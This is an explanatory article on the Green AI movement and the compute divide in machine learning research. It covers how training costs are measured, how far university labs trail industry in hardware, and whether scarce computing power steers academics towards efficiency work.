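# Green AI and the funding incentives behind efficiency research in academic machine learning

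## What does "Green AI" mean, and what did its authors argue?

Green AI is artificial intelligence research that judges a result by the computation it requires as well as its accuracy. Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) named the idea in their position paper *Green AI*, which they released in July 2019 and revised for the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in 2020. They complained that the field prized accuracy and mostly ignored the computation needed to achieve it. If researchers also got credit for efficiency, they argued, AI would do less environmental damage, and people without large computing budgets could keep contributing to it. The idea appeals partly because universities and funders have reason to want both.

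### Some computing terms

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which contain many adjustable values called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and adjusts the parameters to reduce its errors. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to classify a photograph or answer a question. Both mostly happen on GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at the same time. Google designs its own alternative, the TPU. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, and the total number of FLOPs is a standard measure of how much computation a result took.

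The appendix to OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* counts the FLOPs used to train AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Running AlexNet once on one image takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, or 1.5 billion FLOPs. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters, and this triples the figure to 4.5 billion. AlexNet's developers went through the training set of 1.2 million images 90 times, so the total is a little under 500 quadrillion FLOPs. This took five to six days on two GPUs of the time.

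Chips use electricity, and power stations that burn fuel to generate it release carbon dioxide. Emissions equal the energy used multiplied by the carbon dioxide released per unit of energy. A GPU that draws 300 watts for 100 hours uses 30 kilowatt-hours, which produces 15 kilograms of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, but only 1.5 kilograms on a grid that emits 50 grams. Cruz, Franch Gutierrez and Martínez-Fernández (2024), in *Innovating for Tomorrow*, point out that emissions per kilowatt-hour vary with the time of day as well as the region, and that electricity is only part of the environmental harm. Cooling also evaporates water, and manufacturing the hardware emits carbon.

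### Red AI

Schwartz and colleagues started from an estimate that the computation behind deep learning research had risen 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They took the number from OpenAI, whose analysis ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, and found a doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI picked well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, counted the training of one model for each, and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. The figure therefore describes growth in the most compute-intensive published training runs, not in the typical paper. OpenAI also listed important results that had needed little compute, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which took only about sixteen times as much compute as AlexNet.

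The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, down from roughly tenfold a year in the period OpenAI studied, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

Schwartz and colleagues used the term Red AI for research that seeks record accuracy through massive computing power, "essentially 'buying' stronger results". They thought this approach had diminishing returns, because a steady gain in accuracy takes an exponentially larger model, and something similar holds for training data. In one comparison of image models, almost 35% more computation raised accuracy by half a percentage point. They said several times that Red AI had taught the field a great deal, but they objected that it had crowded out everything else.

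"Green AI" examined 60 papers from three leading conferences, ACL 2018 (computational linguistics), NeurIPS 2018 (machine learning) and CVPR 2019 (computer vision), and classified each by whether it presented its main contribution as better accuracy, better efficiency, both, or something else. Accuracy was the target in 90% of the ACL papers, 80% of the NeurIPS papers and 75% of the CVPR papers. Only 10% of the ACL papers and 20% of the CVPR papers argued for a new efficiency result.

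At NeurIPS, 55% of the papers included mathematical guarantees about how performance improves with more examples or more steps, and "Green AI" acknowledges in a footnote that this counts as targeting efficiency. Since 80% of the NeurIPS papers targeted accuracy, at least 35% must have targeted both. The sample is also small. If it contained 20 papers from each conference, a single paper moves a percentage by five points. ACL's gap of 90% to 10% would remain large even if a few papers were misjudged, so the basic finding looks safe for ACL and probably for CVPR. But it describes what researchers advertised, and a paper can advertise accuracy while using hardly any compute.

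### The cost equation and the choice of FLOPs

The authors put the cost of a result into one line:

Cost(R) ∝ E · D · H

R is the result, E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of experiments the researchers run while developing the model. Most of those experiments test hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training.

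Suppose a toy project uses 1 million FLOPs per example and 10,000 training examples, and the researchers try 20 settings before picking the best. The project takes 1 million × 10,000 × 20, or 200 billion FLOPs. A paper that reported only the final run would show 10 billion, a twentieth of the real total. Halving the FLOPs per example reduces the total to 100 billion, and so does stopping after 10 trials. But if the researchers halve the FLOPs per example and then run 60 trials because each one takes less compute, the total rises to 300 billion.

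"Green AI" acknowledges that its equation is a simplification. The equation leaves out the number of passes through the data (90 for AlexNet) and assumes that every trial takes the same amount of computation, but it still shows where the computation goes. For E, the paper cites AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, which needed 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 GPUs to play a single game; for D, a Facebook image model trained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures; and for H, a Google project that trained more than 12,800 networks in search of a good design. OpenAI's figures for that project show how much H can matter, since each network took only about a third as much computation to train as AlexNet, but the whole search took some 4,000 times as much.

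Engineers worked on efficiency long before anyone called it green, because they wanted models that fit on a phone or react fast enough for a self-driving car. Schwartz and colleagues observed that most of this work lowers E, the computation needed to process one example, at inference. It leaves D (the size of the training set) and H (the number of hyperparameter experiments) unchanged, so it does little to reduce the computation used in research itself.

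"Green AI" compares several ways to measure efficiency. Carbon emissions are what researchers ultimately want to reduce, but they depend on the local power supply, so the same experiment can get different scores in two cities. Electricity use avoids that problem, and GPUs often measure their own consumption, but a laboratory with newer chips gets a better score for running an identical method. Running time also depends on the hardware, and it changes with whatever else the machine is doing. The number of parameters doesn't depend on hardware, but it is a poor guide to the amount of computation because models use their parameters differently. AlexNet has more parameters than ResNet, a later and more accurate image model, but needs far fewer floating-point operations (FLOPs).

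After rejecting other measures, "Green AI" settled on FLOPs, which it called "FPO" because people use "FLOP" in more than one sense. Anyone can calculate the count from a model's design, and it comes out the same in every laboratory, which helps a referee compare two methods fairly. It is less good for measuring the paper's two concerns, emissions and whether a student can run the model. A FLOP count does not determine emissions, for the reasons the paper gave when it rejected carbon as a unit, and a model with a low count may still need more memory than a student's GPU has. The paper acknowledged the memory problem, and also that two implementations of one model can do very different amounts of work.

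### What the authors wanted, and where they stood

"Green AI" made fairly modest requests. It asked researchers to publish a "price tag" for developing, training and running a model, and to show how accuracy rises with the budget, so that others can compare methods at their own budget. It asked conferences to tell reviewers to value efficiency even in a paper that sets no accuracy record, and organisations to keep releasing trained models so that others need not repeat the training. It proposed Green AI as an option alongside Red AI, which would continue.

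One might ask why AI research should be criticised for being expensive when particle physics is not. Jesse Dodge, one of the two lead authors, addressed this comparison in a podcast interview, Practical AI's *Green AI* (2021). He argued that a biologist can't do the experiment without the laboratory, whereas a machine-learning researcher with a huge budget can test the model at intervals during training and publish those scores at little extra cost, so that researchers with small budgets have something to compare against. This makes comparison possible, but it doesn't let those researchers study what appears only at full scale.

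All four authors (Roy Schwartz, Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni) worked at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Smith also worked at the University of Washington, and Dodge was a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had started the institute in 2014, and Etzioni was its chief executive. In a New York Times story carried by the Las Vegas Sun (2019), Etzioni warned of a field in which "only a handful of places" could do leading work. The authors were thus outside the biggest technology companies and stood to gain if the field began to reward cheaper research.

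Green AI's authors had substantial resources. Their institute had just trained Grover, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 256 TPUs for two weeks at an estimated cost of $25,000. Green AI cites the institute's own public leaderboards as an example of the problem, because they ranked systems by accuracy and left out cost. Any interest the authors had in their conclusion is not an argument against it, and they included their employer in the criticism.

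### Two aims

The two aims of "Green AI", a smaller environmental footprint and wider participation in research, began as separate concerns, though the paper joins them closely. In the Practical AI interview, Schwartz said that he and Dodge had brought "complementary motivations". Schwartz cared about the environment and had noticed how much heat a GPU gives off. Emma Strubell and colleagues' 2019 estimate of the emissions from training language models confirmed his worry. Dodge spoke about inequality. When Dodge started a doctorate in 2013, Dodge could train most models on a second-hand laptop, often within an hour, but by 2019 many models no longer fitted on a single GPU.

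Cutting emissions and widening participation are separate aims, and evidence of progress on one is not evidence of progress on the other. A company that moves its training to a site with hydroelectric power cuts its emissions but doesn't help anyone new enter the field. A government that gives GPUs to universities widens participation but increases electricity use. A more efficient method may also serve only one aim. If a large company uses it to halve its power bill, a student with one GPU is no closer to competing. If a thousand students use it to train models they couldn't have trained before, participation widens whether or not emissions fall.

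In the interview, Schwartz was inclined to agree with people who say that the most expensive experiments do little environmental harm because so few are run. Schwartz thought most of the emissions probably come from inference, which uses little energy each time but happens on an enormous scale. This concession weakens the environmental case against expensive research experiments, the paper's main target, but doesn't affect the case about participation.

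Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2025), in *Climate And Resource Awareness is Imperative to Achieving Sustainable AI*, rate kinds of AI research separately on attention to climate and attention to who has access to resources, and argue that the two aims can conflict. Low-carbon data centres, for instance, need renewable power that many poorer countries lack, so demanding green computing can shut those countries out. They rate Green AI high on climate and low on access, partly because specialised hardware is concentrated in a few big companies. The low access rating is odd, because the Green AI paper's stated goal was to let "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" do good research. They probably rated it low because they apply the label to efficiency techniques in general, including the ones companies use inside their own data centres.

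### AI for green and sustainable AI

AI for green means using AI for environmental ends, such as managing a power grid. Cruz and colleagues, who give the example of making agriculture more sustainable, want to distinguish it clearly from Green AI because the two require different methods and different scientific training. Schwartz and colleagues made the same distinction, mentioning work on emissions from cement plants as important but separate from their subject. A grid-management model that took vast computing power to train could be both AI for green and Red AI.

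*A Systematic Review of Green AI* (Verdecchia, Sallou and Cruz, 2023) applies the distinction inconsistently. It includes only studies about the environmental cost of AI itself, but proposes a definition of Green AI that also covers using AI to reduce humanity's impact on nature. A year later, Cruz argued for keeping the two strictly separate.

The founding definition has also loosened. In 2019 Green AI meant getting new results "without increasing computational cost, and ideally reducing it". The 2020 version, as Verdecchia and colleagues quote it, requires only "taking into account the computational cost". A project that uses more computation than its predecessors and reports how much it used would arguably meet the 2020 definition, though not the 2019 one. In *Green AI*, a review of 103 studies, Rojahn and Grum (2025) list the looser wording as the founding paper's definition and describe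 it as the anchor for much of the later literature.

Work under the label grew quickly. Verdecchia and colleagues found 98 studies up to mid-2022, with 7 from 2019 and 20 from 2020. Of the 98, 75 had only academic authors and 3 had only industry authors. Those proportions may overstate how much efficiency research is academic, because the search began from titles containing "green" or some form of "sustainable", and a company engineer who speeds up a phone model may not use either word. Eighty-one of the studies treated Green AI as energy efficiency, while only 20 dealt with carbon and 9 with the wider ecological footprint.

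"Sustainable AI" is broader still. Van Wynsberghe (2021), in *Sustainable AI*, defined it as a movement to change the whole life of AI products towards "greater ecological integrity and social justice", and included both AI for sustainability and the sustainability of AI. Rojahn and Grum include fair decisions, accessible services and labour rights in supply chains, and reserve Green AI for measurable physical effects. A study of working conditions in chip factories could therefore count as sustainable AI even if it measured no computation. Van Wynsberghe considered the sustainability of AI itself neglected and under-funded, and asked for public money specifically for that branch.

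## How much less computing power do universities have, and does it matter?

The compute divide is the gap in computing power between companies and universities, and among universities. Dodge's story of outgrowing a second-hand laptop was one person's experience, but several research teams have since measured the divide. Their results seem to conflict, because companies train nearly all of the largest models, yet the typical published paper uses about four GPUs.

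### Who trains the largest models

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined who built 650 notable models over time. A model counted as notable if it had many citations, advanced the state of the art or mattered historically, and as large-scale if it ranked in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. Academic labs built about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams built around 81% of them in 2022.

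Academic models did not necessarily shrink, because the compute needed to reach the top quarter kept rising. The compute used to train models doubled about every six months over the period, so a university lab that doubled its own every two years would soon have fallen out of that group. Among models that learn from unlabelled data, the largest that Besiroglu and colleagues found from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Although it ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it used less than 1% of the compute behind industry's largest model.

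More recent counts cover notable models of every size, and universities now produce very few of them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, companies alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies and universities together produced five, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The figures come from a list that Epoch AI's staff curate by hand, so they cover the models that attracted attention, not every model trained.

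Only some notable models are frontier models, meaning those among the most capable of their time, and fewer organizations can train them. Epoch AI counted five labs at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. None is a university or a public body.

### What a frontier model costs

Grok 4, from 2025, is the frontier model with the most detailed public cost estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the training run cost $490 million in hardware and electricity, based on 246 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre GPU. A researcher with four H100s would need about 7,000 years to supply that many hours. Epoch AI also estimated that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, roughly a billion times what AlexNet took in 2012. Both estimates depend on vague public statements by the developer and could be far from the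 true figures.

Newer models may have cost more, but their developers publish less about them. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. The record was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. The database has cost estimates for only some models, so the true record could be higher.

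The final training run is also a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to smaller experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Schwartz and colleagues' cost equation represents this kind of spending with H, the number of experiments.

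A university would be trying to catch up with the frontier, so smaller companies make a fairer comparison. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing, about 23% of it on final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, about 12% of it on final runs. Even a company that can copy what others have learned therefore spends well over $100 million a year. Spending at the frontier has kept growing. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, though this presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

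### Obstacles besides money

Universities are short of engineers as well as chips. In a 2024 study of frontier models, Epoch AI found that hardware made up 47–67% of development costs and research staff 29–49%, and energy made up the small remainder. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so engineers have to divide it among many and keep the parts exchanging results quickly enough that the chips don't sit idle. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that this is a discipline of its own, that hardware failures during training often have to be fixed by hand, and that university groups seldom employ people for either job.

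Academic careers don't reward this work much either. Doctoral students in machine learning usually work alone or in small teams, and they need first-author papers. A student who spends a year keeping a cluster running for a project with fifty authors will be listed somewhere in the middle. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed first authors for *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* and found medians of four contributors and 123 days per project. Projects of that size and length suit the way universities train and hire people, but not the building of a frontier model.

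Researchers also need continuous access to computing power. Many leading industry labs belong to cloud companies or have partnerships with them, so their staff can start an experiment, look at the result and start another. A public computing scheme that grants a fixed block of GPU time works well for a planned run but less well for the experiments needed to decide what to run. This limitation matters because final runs accounted for only a tenth of OpenAI's spending on computing in 2024.

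Besiroglu and colleagues also attribute the divide partly to choice. Academic research covers a wider range of questions, many of which don't need much compute, and academics are often less interested in the small improvements to well-explored areas that industry wants. Some of the divide would therefore probably remain even if universities had unlimited hardware. It's hard to tell how much, because researchers tend to become interested in questions they can answer with the hardware they have.

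### What language researchers said in 2021

Figures about the largest models reveal little about the average researcher. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They ran the survey for 17 days in July 2021, through the mailing list of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and on Twitter. Schwartz and Dodge co-wrote the paper, as did Emma Strubell, whose emissions estimate had influenced Schwartz.

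Of the 229 people who answered the question about GPUs, 62% had fewer than eight. That number mattered at the time because another team had shown that eight GPUs could train BERT, Google's widely used language model from 2018, in a day. Among all respondents, 57.4% had been unable to run an experiment important to one of their projects in the previous year because they lacked computing power. About a third often or always felt that the field would have valued their work more if they had had more computing power.

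Fifteen people, 6.6% of those who answered, each had more than 100 GPUs and together held 85.6% of the total, including one person with 3,000. Lee and colleagues concluded that the main divide was between a few people and everyone else, and they found no evidence that industry as a whole had significantly more compute than academia.

That conclusion needs some care. The survey divided respondents into five groups: students, postdoctoral researchers, heads of academic labs, and researchers at small and at large companies. A first test ranked all respondents by number of GPUs and found a significant difference between the groups. A second test compared the groups' averages two at a time. Because there were ten comparisons, a difference had to have a p-value below 0.005 to count as significant, and none did. The lowest was 0.083, between large companies and heads of academic labs. But when one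 person has 3,000 GPUs and most have fewer than eight, averages vary so much that this kind of test can miss a large difference. The survey also counted GPUs without recording how fast they were.

Besiroglu and colleagues did measure speed, using 2,333 papers from the NeurIPS conference of the same year. Research groups with industry authors reported hardware about five times as powerful on average as groups without them. Around 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, but some had no more computing power than academics. The two studies are compatible if a minority of company researchers have far more computing power than anyone else and the rest have about as much as academics.

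The survey's sample has weaknesses as well. People who are short of GPUs have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about GPUs, which would inflate the 57.4%. But nobody from Africa replied, and only 13.8% of respondents were in Asia or Australia, so the survey may have missed many of the people with the least computing power. Whether researchers are short of GPUs also depends on what they want to do. Those at small companies reported some of the lowest GPU counts and the least trouble running their experiments.

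In the same survey, slightly more than half of respondents were moderately or very concerned about the environmental footprint of NLP, and 10.6% were not concerned at all. Most of those who weren't concerned and gave a reason thought the effect of NLP research on the climate was negligible next to air travel, cars or heavier computing in other sciences. Several said the ACL was the wrong body to deal with climate change. Some respondents preferred government regulation, because large technology companies could ignore the ACL's decisions.

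Schwartz conceded a similar point about scale in the Practical AI interview, saying that the most expensive experiments may do little harm because so few people run them. Yet most respondents blamed research. Three quarters named training as a pressing problem, and 60% named model selection, the trial runs researchers use to choose between versions of a model. Only 20% named inference, which Schwartz thought was probably the largest source of emissions. Respondents from industry, who are more likely to work on models with many users, worried about inference much more than academics did.

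### What papers report about their hardware

Published papers also show what hardware researchers use, when they report it. Hao and colleagues collected 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024, and picked out 5,889 about foundation models, the large general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. They used a language model to extract the hardware details from each paper. The median was four GPUs per paper, but the mean was 46 because a few projects used thousands.

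Most of these papers study existing models. Only 13% dealt with pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of general data, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the others. About half concerned inference, and roughly a third concerned post-training, which adapts an existing model. So it usually takes four GPUs to study or adjust a foundation model that someone else has built.

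The median also comes from a small part of the literature. Hao and colleagues found a GPU count in only about a sixth of the papers and a GPU type in about a quarter, though they label these figures inconsistently. In 312 papers whose authors they also surveyed, the language model they used found a count in 116, while human readers found one in 172. If the model missed a third of the counts everywhere, the share of papers reporting one would be closer to a quarter than a sixth.

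The survey of authors also found that papers often understate how many GPUs a project used. The researchers could compare the published count with the author's own answer for 140 papers. The author had used more GPUs than the paper stated in 46% of them, and fewer in 15%. Respondents said they had left out experiments that didn't make it into the paper, or had reported only their main setup.

Papers now report their hardware more often. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share that named an identifiable GPU rose from about 30% to 57%, and the share that gave both the GPU model and the number of GPUs rose from about 15% to 49%. This is still far from the "price tag" that Schwartz and colleagues had asked for. Chen and colleagues checked 240 papers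 that named their GPUs, and only 92 gave any information about how much the GPUs were used, such as hours of running time.

For papers that gave enough detail, Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs by the maximum speed of each and called the result capability. Median capability rose nearly fourteenfold, from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is exactly what four of Nvidia's A100 GPUs can deliver, which fits Hao and colleagues' median of four. Most of the growth came from newer chips and from setups of three to eight GPUs. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count used nine or more.

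### Do papers with more hardware have more influence?

Chen and colleagues then compared capability with citations, using papers from 2020 to 2023 so that each had time to be cited. In each year, the top fifth of papers by capability accounted for 84–90% of all reported capability but received only 27–32% of the citations and 20–33% of the awards.

Papers that used the most powerful hardware had a modest advantage in citations. Of the papers in the top fifth for hardware capability, 14.5% were among the most cited tenth for their year and conference, compared with 9.1% of the others. However, most of the highly cited papers used less powerful hardware.

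They also compared papers from the same year and conference, on the same topic and with teams of similar size. A tenfold increase in capability was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank among papers on its topic. A different method of ranking papers across fields gave a rise of 1.3 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the same increase in capability was associated with 61% more citations on average. Such a large rise in average citations with so little change in rank suggests that the extra citations go mainly to a few very successful papers.

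Chen and colleagues stress that capability explains less than half a percentage point of the variation in citation rank. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because citations are so unpredictable that hardly any single fact about a paper explains much of the variation. A factor can also have a real effect on the average even if it doesn't help predict individual cases.

Their design could also hide some of the benefit of having more hardware. They compared papers within a topic, but a group with a large cluster can choose to work on language models or AI agents, while a group without one may have to choose sentiment analysis. If topics that need more computing power attract more citations, the comparison leaves out that advantage. Capability is also a poor measure of how much computing a team used, since two teams with eight GPUs each look identical even if one ran them for an afternoon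 and the other for three months.

Both studies look mainly at papers that conferences accepted. If reviewers expect more originality from papers with small experiments, the small-budget papers that get accepted would be unusually good, and comparing accepted papers would make compute look less useful than it is. Hao and colleagues could test this only at ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes the submissions it rejects. The 613 rejected or withdrawn papers used fewer GPUs on average than the accepted ones, but the spread of GPU counts was very similar in both groups, which is mildly reassuring for that one conference. Neither accepted nor rejected papers include the experiments that 57.4% of Lee and colleagues' respondents couldn't run.

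The link between hardware and citations may not be causal, because famous laboratories have more GPUs and also attract citations through their fame. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the authors' earlier citations and their institutions' standing, the rise in rank fell only slightly, from 3.1 to 2.7 points, so the fame they could measure explains little of the rise. They still warn against treating the result as causal.

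### Two claims about universities

People who worry about the compute divide often conflate two claims. The first is that universities can't train frontier models. Counts of who builds these models support it, as do the shortage of engineers and the cost of even a research programme that only follows the frontier. Cheaper chips alone wouldn't change this.

The evidence is mostly against the other claim, that universities can't do influential research. Academia produced 68% of AI publications in 2024, excluding those with unknown affiliations. According to Stanford HAI, academia also had more of the hundred most cited papers than any other sector in every year from 2021 to 2024. Industry working alone had 19 of the hundred in 2022 and six in 2024. Part of that fall may be due to secrecy, because companies get no citations for the methods they keep to themselves, often their best ones. Citations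 therefore measure influence on published research and may miss much of what shapes the leading products.

Much of this academic work depends on models that companies choose to release. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 65 papers at NeurIPS 2021, about 3% of the conference, that studied or experimented with BERT and its relatives. Those researchers could work without Google's computing budget because Google had published the model. According to Stanford HAI, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models in 2025 only through an interface that lets outsiders send requests but not inspect the model, and they released 80 of the 95 without their training code. University researchers can still test how such a model answers, but they can't retrain it with one thing changed to find out why it answers that way. Besiroglu and colleagues feared that this kind of independent scrutiny would become rarer.

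## Why do researchers with few GPUs turn to efficiency?

University researchers can do influential work with four GPUs, but this is harder in a field that ranks results by accuracy. Suppose a company trains a model that scores 92% on a test using 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), and a university lab trains one that scores 90% using 40. The lab loses in a table ranked by accuracy. If the table also lists GPU-hours, the lab has a result worth publishing, because no one else has reached 90% with so little computation. The lab therefore gains whenever reviewers start to care about efficiency.

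Economists would describe this as comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a product if it gives up less to make it than a rival does, even if the rival is better at making it. Suppose a company team could produce either ten accuracy records or ten efficiency results a year, and a university group could produce either a tenth of a record or two efficiency results. The company is better at both, but it gives up a whole record for each efficiency result, while the university gives up only a twentieth of one. The university should therefore work on efficiency.

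The argument therefore doesn't require academics to be better at efficiency than companies. It applies equally well to mathematical theory, or to anything else that needs few GPUs. But unlike theory, efficiency research lets a lab keep working on the same tasks as the big companies and justify the work to the public by pointing to the climate. Researchers also openly cite access as a reason for efficiency work. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026), a review of how to train language models on limited hardware, describes efficiency as "a condition for participation", but denies that small systems can replace frontier infrastructure.

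### Advice from two professors

The frankest insider account is *Choose Your Weapon: Survival Strategies for Depressed AI Academics* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023). Togelius, at New York University, and Yannakakis, at the University of Malta, are tenured professors who study AI for video games. They wrote mainly for younger colleagues and offer thirteen strategies without ranking them.

One option for a lab with few GPUs is to try scaling anyway. The lab might find $50,000 for cloud computing, but training an AI agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in the game Minecraft took nine days on 720 GPUs, which the professors estimate cost a few hundred thousand dollars. That covers only one successful experiment, and most experiments fail the first time.

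A lab can scale down by testing an idea on a toy problem, such as a simple navigation task, to show the idea's advantage over other methods. Togelius and Yannakakis warn that toy problems attract less press and perhaps less funding, and that language problems are hard to scale down beyond a certain point. A lab can also reuse a large model that a company has released and adapt it to a new task, though this works less well if the task is very different from what the model learned. Or it can analyse such a model to find out how it works or how to break it. Togelius and Yannakakis mostly chose a niche field, games, where few large companies make a serious effort, but the most influential conferences may not be interested in such work.

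The professors bring up green AI when discussing small models. They first say that small models can run on a device close to the user, are easier to analyse and help with privacy, then add that "you can also argue for small models from the perspective of *green AI*". The lab's shortage of computing power comes first in this account, and the environment is one of several arguments for a choice the lab has other reasons to make. This is good evidence that some academics see green AI as a useful justification, but not that they are acting in bad faith, since the professors say that small models do reduce the footprint of research.

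The professors are less cheerful about changing a research agenda under pressure. Under the heading "Give up!", they compare letting corporate competition dictate one's research to adjusting it to the priorities of funders such as the European Commission or the US National Science Foundation. They note that following funders might at least bring in some money. They have themselves worked on several funded projects, which helped them secure their positions. A lab that moves to efficient models just as a funder asks for green research could be responding to both pressures, although the professors don't draw that connection.

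They also use "comparative advantage" in another sense, to mean that academics are best placed to take risks, including on ideas that shouldn't work in theory, as was once thought of neural networks. By that measure, an academic who makes a standard model 5% cheaper is wasting the advantage.

### Other ways to respond to scarcity

Some historical evidence suggests that equipment shapes research. *Computers and Science* (2026) examines what happened as universities installed their first computers at different times, comparing subjects that depended heavily on calculation with those that didn't. Within a decade of installation, research had shifted towards simulation, methods and computational theory, and away from empirical work. A shortage of computers presumably shifts research too, though not necessarily towards efficiency.

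Besiroglu and colleagues studied about 1.2 million papers from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning between 2012 and 2021. When words related to computing power became 10% more common in a subfield's abstracts, the share of papers with only academic authors fell by 1.73%. This suggests that academics play a smaller role where research needs a lot of hardware. But the list of words includes "budget", "footprint" and "CO2", so a paper on cheaper training would count as compute-heavy. The result can't show whether academics moved into efficiency or into something else.

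A smaller study, *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), classified 100 papers from EMNLP 2022, a conference on language processing. Academia produced 11 papers that analysed existing models or methods, and industry produced five. Academia also produced 18 papers that claimed a record in some special setting, such as adapting a model by changing only a few of its parameters, and industry produced 17. If the comparative-advantage argument is right, academics should dominate these settings, because they face fewer rivals and the work may need less computing power. The sample is small, and many special settings have nothing to do with computing power, but the study gives no sign that academics dominated the work that needs less of it.

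Others stick to topics that never needed much hardware, such as syntax and sentiment analysis, where Chen and colleagues found generally less powerful GPU setups. Some researchers leave academia. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking publications to US employment records, and examined why universities struggle to keep them. Money is part of the explanation, as the title suggests, so not everyone leaves for the GPUs.

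Scarcity may also matter less than the argument assumes. In a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, *Resource Democratization* found more concern about talent and data than about computing power, with few differences between academia and industry. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports from what appears to be the same survey that academics spent less on computing but used similar amounts of hardware. These findings seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' survey, in which most language researchers had been unable to run an important experiment. One possible explanation is that people who have already moved to topics that need less computing power no longer feel short of GPUs. If so, a survey would miss the people the argument is about.

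### The Chinese test

In October 2022, the United States created something close to an experiment when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, making computing power scarcer for a whole country's researchers. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* concludes that "scarcity fosters innovation", because Chinese companies responded with very efficient ways to train models. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) disputes this, pointing out that leading American companies were also constantly improving efficiency and that a shortage of chips limits experimentation.

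Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, used keyword lists to find papers on topics such as compressing models, cutting training costs and running AI on small devices. For each quarter, they subtracted the American count from the Chinese count and compared the gap with that of the third quarter of 2022, just before the U.S. chip export restrictions. They report that China's relative emphasis on efficiency grew afterwards.

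Their measure doesn't quite show that, because it uses counts rather than shares. Suppose China and the United States each start with 1,000 contributions on efficiency. If Chinese output then doubles in every area of AI while American output stays the same, the gap grows by 1,000, even though Chinese researchers still devote the same share of their work to efficiency. Chinese AI research did grow quickly in these years. The data also begin in 2022, so they provide little evidence about the trend before the restrictions. The result is consistent with scarcity driving people towards efficiency, but rapid growth in every area could also produce it.

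### What influential papers mean by efficiency

Most of the influential papers in machine learning mention efficiency, which suggests that interest in it extends beyond researchers with few GPUs. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences with the qualities each presented as desirable. Efficiency appeared in 84% of the papers and performance in 96%.

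Schwartz and colleagues found efficiency less often than Birhane and colleagues did, but they looked only at a paper's main contribution, while Birhane and colleagues counted any paper with at least one sentence approving of efficiency. A paper can briefly praise its method as efficient and still be mainly about accuracy.

In these papers, "efficiency" could mean that a method was fast, used little memory or needed few labelled examples. Only 15% of the papers that valued efficiency, or about 13 papers, valued using few resources. More often, efficiency meant "the ability to scale up, not to save resources". If each step takes less computation, a team can train a larger model on the same hardware. Birhane and colleagues quote praise for a system that uses resources efficiently on a single machine and also scales to thousands of machines. None of the 100 papers gave evidence that efficiency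 helped poorly equipped researchers or reduced emissions.

The sample has limits. Half of the papers date from 2008 and 2009, and nearly all the others predate the term "Green AI". Highly cited papers also come disproportionately from well-equipped organisations. Of those from 2018 and 2019, 55% had at least one author at a company. The sample shows what efficiency meant to the most successful researchers, but a lab with four GPUs may well mean something else by it.

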